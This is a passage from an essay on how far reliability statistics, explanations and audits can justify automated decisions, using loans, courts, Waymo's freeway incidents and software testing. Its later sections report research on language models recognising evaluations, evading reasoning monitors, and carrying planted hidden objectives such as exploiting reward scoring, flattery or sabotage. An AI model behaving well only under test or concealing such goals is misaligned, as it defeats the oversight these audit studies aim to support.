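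*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) is the classic statement of the problem. In its example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The particular events in her eyes and brain that caused this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a *type* of process can be reliable, and these events belong to many types. They are a case of seeing something, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more so. Because she is looking through a window, they are also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually fails.

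Conee and Feldman say that reliabilists must identify the relevant type of process, and that their choice must meet three conditions. It must follow a general principle rather than be made case by case. It must have plausible implications about which beliefs are justified. And it must not covertly rely on another theory of justification, for instance by sorting beliefs according to whether they are based on good or bad evidence. Without such a principle, they think, reliabilism is like the theory that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

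Others are more hopeful. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) surveys the main replies, one of which is to use the types of process that people naturally pick out. In an experiment by Jönsson, people watched clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and said how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Separate groups rated how reliable the characters' methods were and how justified their beliefs were, and the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated.

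This is some evidence that people share a sense of which types matter, but it would not help the nurse much. If asked how the lender reached its decision, most people would presumably say that a computer assessed her application. Her problem is not visible in the success rate for that type, which is 95%.

Another reply, from Lyons, defines the type by the procedure a mind is following and any psychological factors that systematically affect how that procedure works. For Smith, these include the light and how closely she is paying attention. Lyons was writing about people, but the idea applies quite naturally to the lender's model. If the model works differently when a file contains little information, the length of the file should be part of the type, and the nurse's figure is 60%. Her occupation would count only if it also changed how the model worked. The lender would have to examine the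 model or experiment on it to apply this test, so even a defence based purely on reliability may require some knowledge of how the model reaches its decisions.

Michael Bishop thinks that reliabilism's rivals must also solve the generality problem. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagrees and treats it as a problem for process reliabilism and a few similar theories. If Bishop is right, the problem is no reason to prefer explanations to reliability.

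A regulator could require every lender to report error rates for applicants with little credit history, recent immigrants and other groups it has reason to worry about, even if philosophers have not settled the question. The choice of groups would be a convention that people could reasonably dispute, but the requirement would stop lenders from choosing whichever figure looked best.

### A guarantee for the average applicant

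Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a range around each prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. It works with any model. Suppose the lender wants to predict how much of a $10,000 loan each applicant would repay. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction, which the lender could use like this:

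1. It divides its past borrowers into two sets and trains a model, μ, on only one of them.
2. It uses the model to predict what each of the n borrowers in the other set repaid, and records the size of each error, R = |Y − μ(X)|. Here X stands for the facts about a borrower and Y for the amount repaid.
3. It chooses how often it is willing to be wrong, α, which might be 5%. It then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This error is the threshold, q.
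4. For a new applicant with facts x, it gives the range C(x), which runs from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

If the second set contains 99 borrowers, the position is 0.95 × 100 = 95. Say the 95th smallest error is $1,800. If the model predicts that the nurse would repay $7,000, her range is $5,200 to $8,800. The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

In words, the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the amount that a new applicant would repay.

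If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 borrowers, her error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no bigger than the threshold. The lender doesn't need to assume anything about how income or debt affects repayment, but does have to assume that new applicants resemble past borrowers. That would be false in a recession, or if the lender had carefully selected the people it lent to in the past.

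This guarantee is impressive for so little effort, but its probability, like the lender's 95%, is only an average over everyone who might apply. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25, who would not be helped by the accuracy of other people's predictions. This would happen if people under 25 made up 4% of her patients and she was right for 99% of the others.

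What the nurse wants is called conditional coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

This means the range has at least a 95% chance of being right for people with exactly her income, debts and history. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When facts such as income can take any value, a method that guaranteed it would have to give almost everyone a range of infinite expected length. For the nurse's loan, this would be like telling her she will repay something between nothing and the full amount.

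A lender has probably never seen anyone exactly like the applicant it is assessing. It has seen people who resemble her, but their records help predict how much she will repay only if similar people tend to repay similar amounts. That assumption is usually sensible, and with enough data, methods that rely on it can come close to conditional coverage. It is least useful for an applicant with little credit history, because the lender has few similar people to compare her with.

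Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, one that covered every group above a certain size instead of every individual. If the lender wants to be right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up 4% or more of applicants, one crude way is to use ranges that are right 99.8% of the time overall. Even if every mistake fell on a single group making up 4% of applicants, they would affect only 0.2 / 4, or 5%, of its members.

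These ranges would be very wide. The lender would need at least 499 borrowers in its second set to calculate one, and with exactly 499 it would have to use the largest error among them. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that many researchers have since looked for stronger guarantees for specific inputs, but these limits still apply.

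The lender can do much better if it chooses the groups in advance. It could calculate one threshold from borrowers with thin files, perhaps $4,000, and another from everyone else, perhaps $1,600. The nurse's range would then reflect how little the lender knows about people like her. For someone in several groups, the lender could calculate a threshold for each and use the largest. Barber and colleagues also consider groups of people similar to a given person, and show that the ranges have to widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

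A similar technique for models that predict probabilities, called multicalibration, adjusts a model until its average prediction is close to the actual default rate in every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. The list can be long, but each group has to be big enough to measure. For a 95% range, the lender needs at least 19 people in a group, so it can't offer a separate guarantee to nurses with thin files when it knows of only five. Group guarantees would still have exposed the problem with the advertised 95% if someone had put thin files on the list.

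### The gatecrasher and the bus

Even a good statistic about the right group may seem the wrong kind of reason for a decision about one person. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades, often using an example that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of a ticket, with no evidence about him in particular. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%. A civil claim usually only has to be more likely true than false, so the organisers should apparently win. On the same evidence, they could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

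Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a more extreme version in which only ten of the thousand spectators paid. It still seems wrong to convict a spectator just because he was there, though a court would readily convict on a video recording that was no more reliable.

Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* discusses a driver who is injured when she swerves to avoid a weaving taxi and hits a parked car. The driver knows only that it was a taxi and that two companies operate in the town. If 60% of the taxis belong to Red Cab, it was probably one of theirs, but Thomson thinks a court needs individualised evidence. According to a summary by MIT OpenCourseWare, she proposes that such evidence has a close causal connection with the fact it supports. A witness who saw a red taxi would provide it, because the taxi's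 colour would have caused what she saw. Red Cab's market share has no such connection with the accident.

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's proposal and instead use a test called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They compare two people who believe their lottery tickets have lost. One knows only that the odds of winning were a million to one. The other has checked the numbers in a newspaper, and after allowing for misprints, her chance of being wrong is also one in a million. Most people would say only the second person *knows* she has lost. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, whereas the first person would have gone on believing he had lost.

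The same test distinguishes eyewitness testimony from market-share evidence. Suppose a bus causes an accident, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. If the bus had belonged to someone else, she would probably have said something different. A court that relied only on the company's 70% share of local buses would blame the company whichever bus was involved.

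Michael Pardo argues that the law should care about safety, meaning whether a belief formed in the same way could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Blome-Tillmann offers counterexamples to both the causal test and the sensitivity test in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. He also argues that, under either test, a court that convicts an innocent person is always at fault. This is a serious objection, since excellent evidence sometimes misleads honest courts. Real courts are also not entirely consistent. In 1980, a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on the grounds that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

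Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children, either one that convicts only on evidence that meets philosophers' standards or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think anyone who chose the first would be making a fetish of knowledge. They distrust statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. If a court will hold a spectator liable whether or not he buys a ticket, he has no reason to buy one.

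This is a strong argument for using an accurate model, even an unexplained one. But the parents in the example don't know what will happen to their children. A parent who knew that her daughter would have a thin credit file would not choose a lender by its overall accuracy. Enoch and colleagues reasonably set the reference class problem aside, since their paper is about something else, but their comparison of the two systems depends on which people the error rates describe.

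### Which objections an explanation would answer

A credit model uses facts about the applicant, but whether that makes it more like a witness than a market share depends on what it does with them. Suppose 60% of applicants with thin files would default. One model refuses all of them and is right 60% of the time. Another uses their rent payments and is right for 60% of those who would default and 60% of those who would repay. The two models are equally accurate for this group, but if the nurse were certain to repay, the first would still have refused her, while the second would probably have approved her.

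With only a letter, the lender could give the applicant a faithful explanation that showed which kind of model had refused her. If the reason was her thin file, she could object that she had been treated like the spectator at the rodeo. If the reason was two missed rent payments, that objection would be much weaker. Error rates could also reveal the difference, because the model that relies on thin files refuses every thin-file applicant who would have repaid, but to measure this the lender would have to run an experiment in which it made loans it would normally refuse.

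Thomson's demand is harder to apply to loans, because a future default cannot have caused today's evidence. The evidence could still be connected with the default in other ways. Large debts might help cause a default, and losing a job might cause both missed rent and a later default. An explanation citing the nurse's debts would therefore come closer to meeting the demand than one citing her postcode.

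Medical scans fit Thomson's account better. A tumour causes the shadow on a scan, so a model that responds to the shadow is using individualised evidence. A model that responds to a cancer hospital's label on the scan is using evidence closer to a market share. The two models might be equally accurate in testing, and an explanation could help a doctor tell them apart.

However, a statistical judgement is still statistical after it has been explained. The nurse's missed payments are facts about her, but they count against her only because people who missed payments in the past defaulted more often. She could ask how much more often, and whether this holds for people who have just moved from abroad and were waiting for a bank account. The explanation puts her in a new reference class, which again raises the problem of how to choose one. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that eyewitness evidence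 is partly statistical too, since courts rely on an eyewitness because similar witnesses are usually right.

The decision to reject the nurse was sensitive if the model would have approved her had she been someone who would repay. A counterfactual explanation does not establish this, because it describes what the model would have done with different data. It could truthfully state, for example, that the model would have approved her if she had paid her rent on time. But she may be someone who would repay and still have the same two missed payments.

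An explanation, however faithful, will therefore not satisfy someone who objects to any prediction based on other people's behaviour, but it may satisfy someone who objects that the lender ignored relevant facts about her. If the nurse learns that the missed payments decided her case, she can show that her bank delayed both transfers. The lender's error rates did not reflect those delays, and without the explanation she would not have known they mattered.

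## Whether assurance can rule out rare and hidden failures

A fault can be too rare to show up in any group's error rate. Suppose a bug in a lender's software reads an apostrophe in a surname as a record of bankruptcy, so the lender wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000. A test on 2,000 past borrowers has an 82% chance of never triggering the bug. If the lender handles a million applications a year, it will refuse about 100 people a year because of the bug.

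### What a clean test record proves

Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one case, and suppose the cases are independent, so that failing on one makes failure on the next no more or less likely. The system passes one case with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who has seen n passes and no failures can't conclude that p is zero, but she can rule out any value of p that would have made a clean record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest value she cannot rule out is the solution to

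(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1% after 300 cases without a failure, and below 0.1% after 3,000. The lender would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering the apostrophe bug.

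"Probably" here means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of this length would turn up at least one failure at least 95% of the time. This does not make it 95% likely that the rate is below 3/n, because that likelihood also depends on how likely a low rate seemed before the test.

The lender also has to recognise a failure when it sees one. Its model already refuses some people who would have repaid, so the refusal of a borrower because his name has an apostrophe would look like one more ordinary mistake. The lender could include him in its test and still not find the bug.

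*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles.

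One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The company could instead accept 50% confidence, as car makers sometimes do for components. That would take only 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is low enough, the company would have to wait for 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

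### Software that must almost never fail

Some software has to be much more reliable than a car. If an aircraft's controls must fail less than once in a billion hours, then by the rule of three, engineers would have to test them for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. If engineers tested ten copies at once, about as many as they can usually afford, they would wait an average of about 114,000 years to see the first failure.

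Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. Finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years, because failures would be so rare by then.

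Testing is more practical for software that runs seldom and takes little time to test. A single copy of a fast system would need 1.14 million years of testing, but a system that handles one input a day would need 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A credit model is more like the second system than like an aircraft's controls, and the lender could run it on millions of invented applicants in an afternoon. But nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid, so the lender could check only for failures it had defined in advance. For example, if someone had thought of apostrophes, the lender could find the bug very quickly by removing them from surnames and seeing whether the decision changed.

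Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also finds that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Barrett and colleagues point out that moving from everyday reliability to aviation standards takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. Testing cannot supply all of that evidence. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have to rely on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can confirm when they choose between methods of building such software.

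### Waymo and the construction closure

Few AI systems have a longer record of use than Waymo's driverless taxis, which had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the taxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

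Road injuries are common enough that a few million miles of driving can reveal a large difference in injury rates. Deaths are too rare for that, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare death rates, even though it has driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite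 earlier corrective measures. Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars hit nothing. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, the second halt of the year according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only, because it has driven too few miles on freeways for a statistical comparison. It began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The figure also counts only crashes that injured someone, so until a car hit and injured a worker, Waymo's cars could have entered closures every day without adding to the total.

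The record therefore provides strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, but almost no evidence about how they behave at a closed freeway lane. Even on city streets, the benefit varies, with injury crashes reduced by 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

To find out why the three cars entered the closure, investigators would have to examine what each car's sensors detected and how its software interpreted the data. The cars might have missed the cones, or detected them but relied on a map that showed the lane as open. They might also have recognised the closure and calculated that they could drive through it. Each fault needs a different repair, and investigators can't tell from a crash rate which one to make. Incursions continued after Waymo's earlier corrections, which suggests that those corrections fixed only part of the problem. An action-level explanation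 is most valuable in a case like this, where one decision may reveal a flaw that affects many others.

Three cars from one company presumably run much the same software, so whatever misled one could mislead hundreds. If three unrelated human drivers made the same mistake, the signs might be to blame. Because a thousand cars from one fleet passing the same closure are closer to one test than to a thousand, the independence that the rule of three requires is hard to find in a fleet.

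The DMV left Waymo's cars on the streets where the evidence for their safety is good and removed them from the roads where it is thin. Because the record doesn't cover freeways, it gives limited support to the argument that the ban will cost lives by sending passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. According to Paoletto, Waymo will have to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return. To show that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an incursion. Staged closures would provide these faster than ordinary driving, but they would have to be varied enough to stand in for real ones.

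### When conditions change

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for cases like those in the test. Later cases may be different, as when a car is moved from streets to freeways.

Suppose a system never fails in ordinary cases but fails in 5% of unusual ones. A test of 3,000 cases includes only three unusual ones, and there is an 86% chance that the system passes all three. If it does, the tester reports a failure rate below 0.1%. A year later, unusual cases make up 10% of all cases. The failure rate is now 0.5%, five times the reported limit, although the system has not changed and the tester's calculation was correct.

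A lender could run into this by advertising abroad, which would bring in many applicants with thin credit files. The remedy is to test unusual cases separately and in much larger numbers, but someone has to know which unusual cases matter. Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there, and they still entered the closure.

The system can change as well. Strictly speaking, a test applies only to the version tested, so an update that fixes one fault sets n back to zero. Few organisations could start counting again after every update. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too few to support a firm conclusion. The combined miles are a reasonable measure of the cars' overall effect but weaker evidence about the current software, which Waymo evaluates separately before release with a safety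 case and a range of tests.

People can also search for failures, so a fault that affects one case in a million in testing can become common once someone profits from it. If word spread that a lender's model approved anyone who claimed to be a dentist, many applicants would falsely claim to be one.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing is harder still if the system can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave well only during tests. Someone could also build this difference into a system on purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that polluted less during official emissions tests.

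The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate. Suppose a language model recognises a share r of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other n × (1 − r) tests provide any information about how it behaves the rest of the time, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, 3,000 clean tests show only that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of real cases, rather than fewer than 0.1%. If it recognises every test, a million clean results put no limit on how often it misbehaves in real cases. Nobody can directly measure r, the share of tests the model recognises, though researchers have begun to study how well models can tell tests from real use.

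*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (March 2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger measured how hard it was to distinguish test situations from real work. An automated auditor invented the situations, in which a coding model might cheat. They scored only 4.6% on the researchers' scale. The score rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code to build the situations from.

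Making the tests more realistic did not significantly change how often the models cheated. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that cheated only when it did not detect a test should have cheated more in the realistic version. But the more realistic tests were still fairly easy to distinguish from real work, so a model that was good at detecting tests might have behaved well in both versions.

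OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, also relays a finding that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These signs of test awareness make the model's good results weaker evidence, but they don't show that the results were false, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. A fall in the number of signs would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have noticed fewer tests or just written about them less often.

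The lender's two limits, on income and debt, avoid these problems because they produce the same result no matter who is watching. The worry is greater for models that are better at working out their situation, and those are also the systems whose failures could do the most damage.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

If a model's behaviour in tests is unreliable evidence, researchers could look for signs of a flaw in its internal calculations or training data. To find out whether this works, they need a model with a known flaw that is kept secret from the people searching for it.

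In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe an experiment in which one group trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train models. The model did things it believed the scoring system rewarded, even when users did not want them, and did not admit this when asked. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective.

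Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's internals and training data, and they combined several methods, including talking with the model, searching the data and using a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. With so few teams, skill or luck could account for some of the difference. The successful teams also had both kinds of access, so the result does not show how much each kind helped.

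People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it many times from the same starting point. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they succeeded 42% of the time. Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so they might do worse on a new one.

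*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provided a much broader test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was flattering every user. Another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

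With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collected the responses. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but slightly lowered it on the groups that resisted questioning most strongly.

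One of these tools adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest. The adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the investigator had the right evidence but misread it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool picked up features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

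One of the individual successes involved a group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in only one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, but in eight when it could also see the models' features, some of which were about regulation and criticism of government. With each of two tools that only used prompts, it found the bias in 15.

These results don't settle how much interpretability can contribute. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, and a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence. Researchers also planted the behaviours with a narrow kind of training, which Sheshadri and colleagues note can leave traces that are easier to find than those of a flaw that emerged by itself. But the experiment counts against assuming that access to a model's internals will reveal what testing missed.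 Its results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models, and on the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Whether looking inside can rule a flaw out

In all these experiments, the auditors knew or had good reason to suspect that there was something to find. An auditor of a new model does not know whether there is, and has to decide when to stop looking. Anthropic calls this one of the two major challenges for audits, since auditors who find nothing may have missed a serious problem.

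Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can rule out rare and hidden failures. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that even a method that could often detect deception would have much more trouble showing that a model was free of it. Current tools, such as Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, capture only part of what happens inside a model, and a flaw could be in the part that nobody has interpreted.

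An auditor's past successes don't guarantee much either. Another of Anthropic's agents found seven out of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Even an auditor who found all 14 of the behaviours in *AuditBench* could claim only that she misses fewer than about one in five flaws of that kind, and real flaws might be of a different kind.

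Anthropic has also designed a blind test of its pre-release audit of models. An auditor examines five models, three of which researchers have trained to sabotage work, for example by deleting data. These three generally misbehave only when people use them inside the company, but they do not try to avoid detection. This is a sensible first test, because an audit that missed them would be of little use. Even a perfect score would not show how well the audit works on a model that does try to avoid detection.

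The sceptics are right about large language models, but their argument does not apply to every model. Anyone who reads the lender's two limits can see that they contain no exception for people with apostrophes in their names, though the bug might still be in the software that supplies data to the limits. A verifier can prove that a small network never refuses someone because of a higher income. Inspecting models like these can show that a particular flaw is absent, because auditors can examine the whole model and somebody has stated the flaw precisely. With a large language model, auditors usually can't examine the whole model and don't have a precise statement of the flaw.

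Nanda still recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, so that each has a chance to catch what the others miss. On this view, interpretability is useful if it provides evidence that does not share the weaknesses of ordinary testing, even if that evidence does not prove that a model is safe.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious hidden flaw. It runs behavioural tests that would catch such a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The tests find nothing, so the chance of a flaw falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. The company then examines the model's internals, using a method with the same 60% success rate, and again finds nothing. The chance falls further, to about 1.7%, if the two methods miss flaws independently, but stays at 4.3% if they miss exactly the same flaws.

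The value of the second method therefore depends on independence, which engineers have wrongly assumed before. To make software more reliable, they sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because separate teams found the same parts of the problem difficult.

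Independence is also nearly impossible to check when failures are rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so engineers who assume independence expect two versions to fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, they could test the system for a century and would most likely never see a joint failure.

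Behavioural tests and interpretability could easily miss the same flaws. Several of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues used to examine a model's internals recorded its activity as it answered 50 general questions. If a flaw is active only in circumstances that none of the questions create, the model's answers will look normal and its internal activity may too. Searching the training data does not depend on finding the right question, so it may be more independent of behavioural testing than examining the model's activity is. But an auditor who has only the finished model cannot search that data, and a bank that buys a model from a developer would usually be in this position.

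## Whether people can challenge a decision, and what the law gives them

If testers miss the apostrophe bug, only the people it affects are left to find it. About 100 of them are refused each year, and each sees only their own refusal. A woman named O'Brien who has never been bankrupt could easily get the decision reversed, but she would first have to learn that the lender thinks she has been.

Huang and Grote examine how far counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result, would help people such as loan applicants challenge a decision. For each of the main ways a decision can go wrong, they ask whether such an explanation gives someone grounds to demand a review. They assume the model decides alone. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant also has to find out how the officer used the model's output.

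### Discrimination

Kyle Behm, the job applicant who scored "red" on a personality test, needed to establish the counterfactual that employers would have interviewed him if he had scored higher. Otherwise, the test had not kept him from getting the jobs. He also had to show that his bipolar disorder had caused his low score and did not matter for the work. Reports from his earlier jobs showed that the disorder had not affected his performance, but another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

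Other counterfactuals need less support. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. A program that searches for the smallest change might report only the missing year. They argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because there is no neutral way to measure which change is smallest. This seems right. If his race made the difference, he has a complaint even if other changes would also have got him the job.

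But somebody has to ask about race, and the number of questions grows quickly. With two forbidden facts, race and gender, there are three counterfactuals to check: that Kenji's sister would have got the job if she were white, if she were a man, or if she were a white man. Only the last might be true. If there are k forbidden facts, each with one alternative value, each fact can be changed or left alone. That gives 2ᵏ combinations, one of which changes nothing, so the number to check is

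2ᵏ − 1

Five facts with two possible values each can be combined in 31 ways other than the applicant's own, and ten such facts in 1,023. Facts with more than two values add more combinations. For example, five racial categories, two genders and six age bands make 60 combinations, so each applicant has 59 alternatives.

Huang and Grote treat this growth as a serious drawback, but with a small model an employer could run 1,023 versions of one application in moments and report only those that changed the result. A harder problem is that many models never receive the forbidden fact. If race is not an input, changing an applicant's race does nothing, even though her postcode may be standing in for it. The personality test could likewise have stood in for Behm's diagnosis without the diagnosis being an input. Someone has to suspect a proxy like this in order to find it.

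An auditor could look for discrimination in a hiring test by comparing how often it rejects people with and without bipolar disorder. But she would need to know who has the disorder, and employers rarely do. Group figures can also hide discrimination against individuals. Suppose a model rejects 20 women only because they are women and 20 equally qualified men only because they are men. The rejection rates for women and men could be identical, yet all 40 people would have grounds for complaint.

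### When the pattern does not fit the person

A model can rely on an acceptable pattern that does not hold for a particular person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not predict this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. He can argue that even if the model is 95% accurate, he is among the 5% of people it gets wrong.

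To make this argument, he has to receive the counterfactual about his diet rather than one about his sleep, for example. He also has to know something about iron, anaemia and his own condition. The hospital cannot easily choose the right counterfactual for him, because it would have to know where its model goes wrong, and if it knew that, it could correct the model instead.

Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so Yaojun may have found a bad reason for a correct prediction. That is still enough for contestability under Huang and Grote's definition, which requires only a serious possibility of error, but the review might go against him.

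An auditor would probably miss the fault. If three of the 2,000 patients in a test had thalassaemia, wrong predictions for all three would barely change the accuracy figure, and she would have no reason to look at those patients separately unless a doctor suggested it.

### Errors in the file or the arithmetic

In the last of their cases, Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses her because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank's figure might be wrong because of a typing mistake, an old record or a wrong formula. She would discover the error if she knew her ratio was 30% and the bank told her that it would have approved her with a ratio below 40%. But the bank might instead send her a different counterfactual, such as one about the size of her deposit, which would be true but wouldn't reveal the error.

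Huang and Grote think the bank should simply show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct. This would catch most, but not all, errors of this kind. Suppose Aisha earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 towards her debts, including $750 for a car. The bank's software counts the car loan twice and calculates a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. Her record lists her income and each of her loans correctly, so she would say it is correct. To catch the error, she also needs to see the figures the bank calculated from the record.

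An auditor would quickly find the wrong formula by redoing the calculation for a few dozen applicants. To look for typing mistakes, she could check a sample of files against payslips and report that 2% contain an error, but this would help Aisha only if her own file was in the sample.

### What an auditor could find instead

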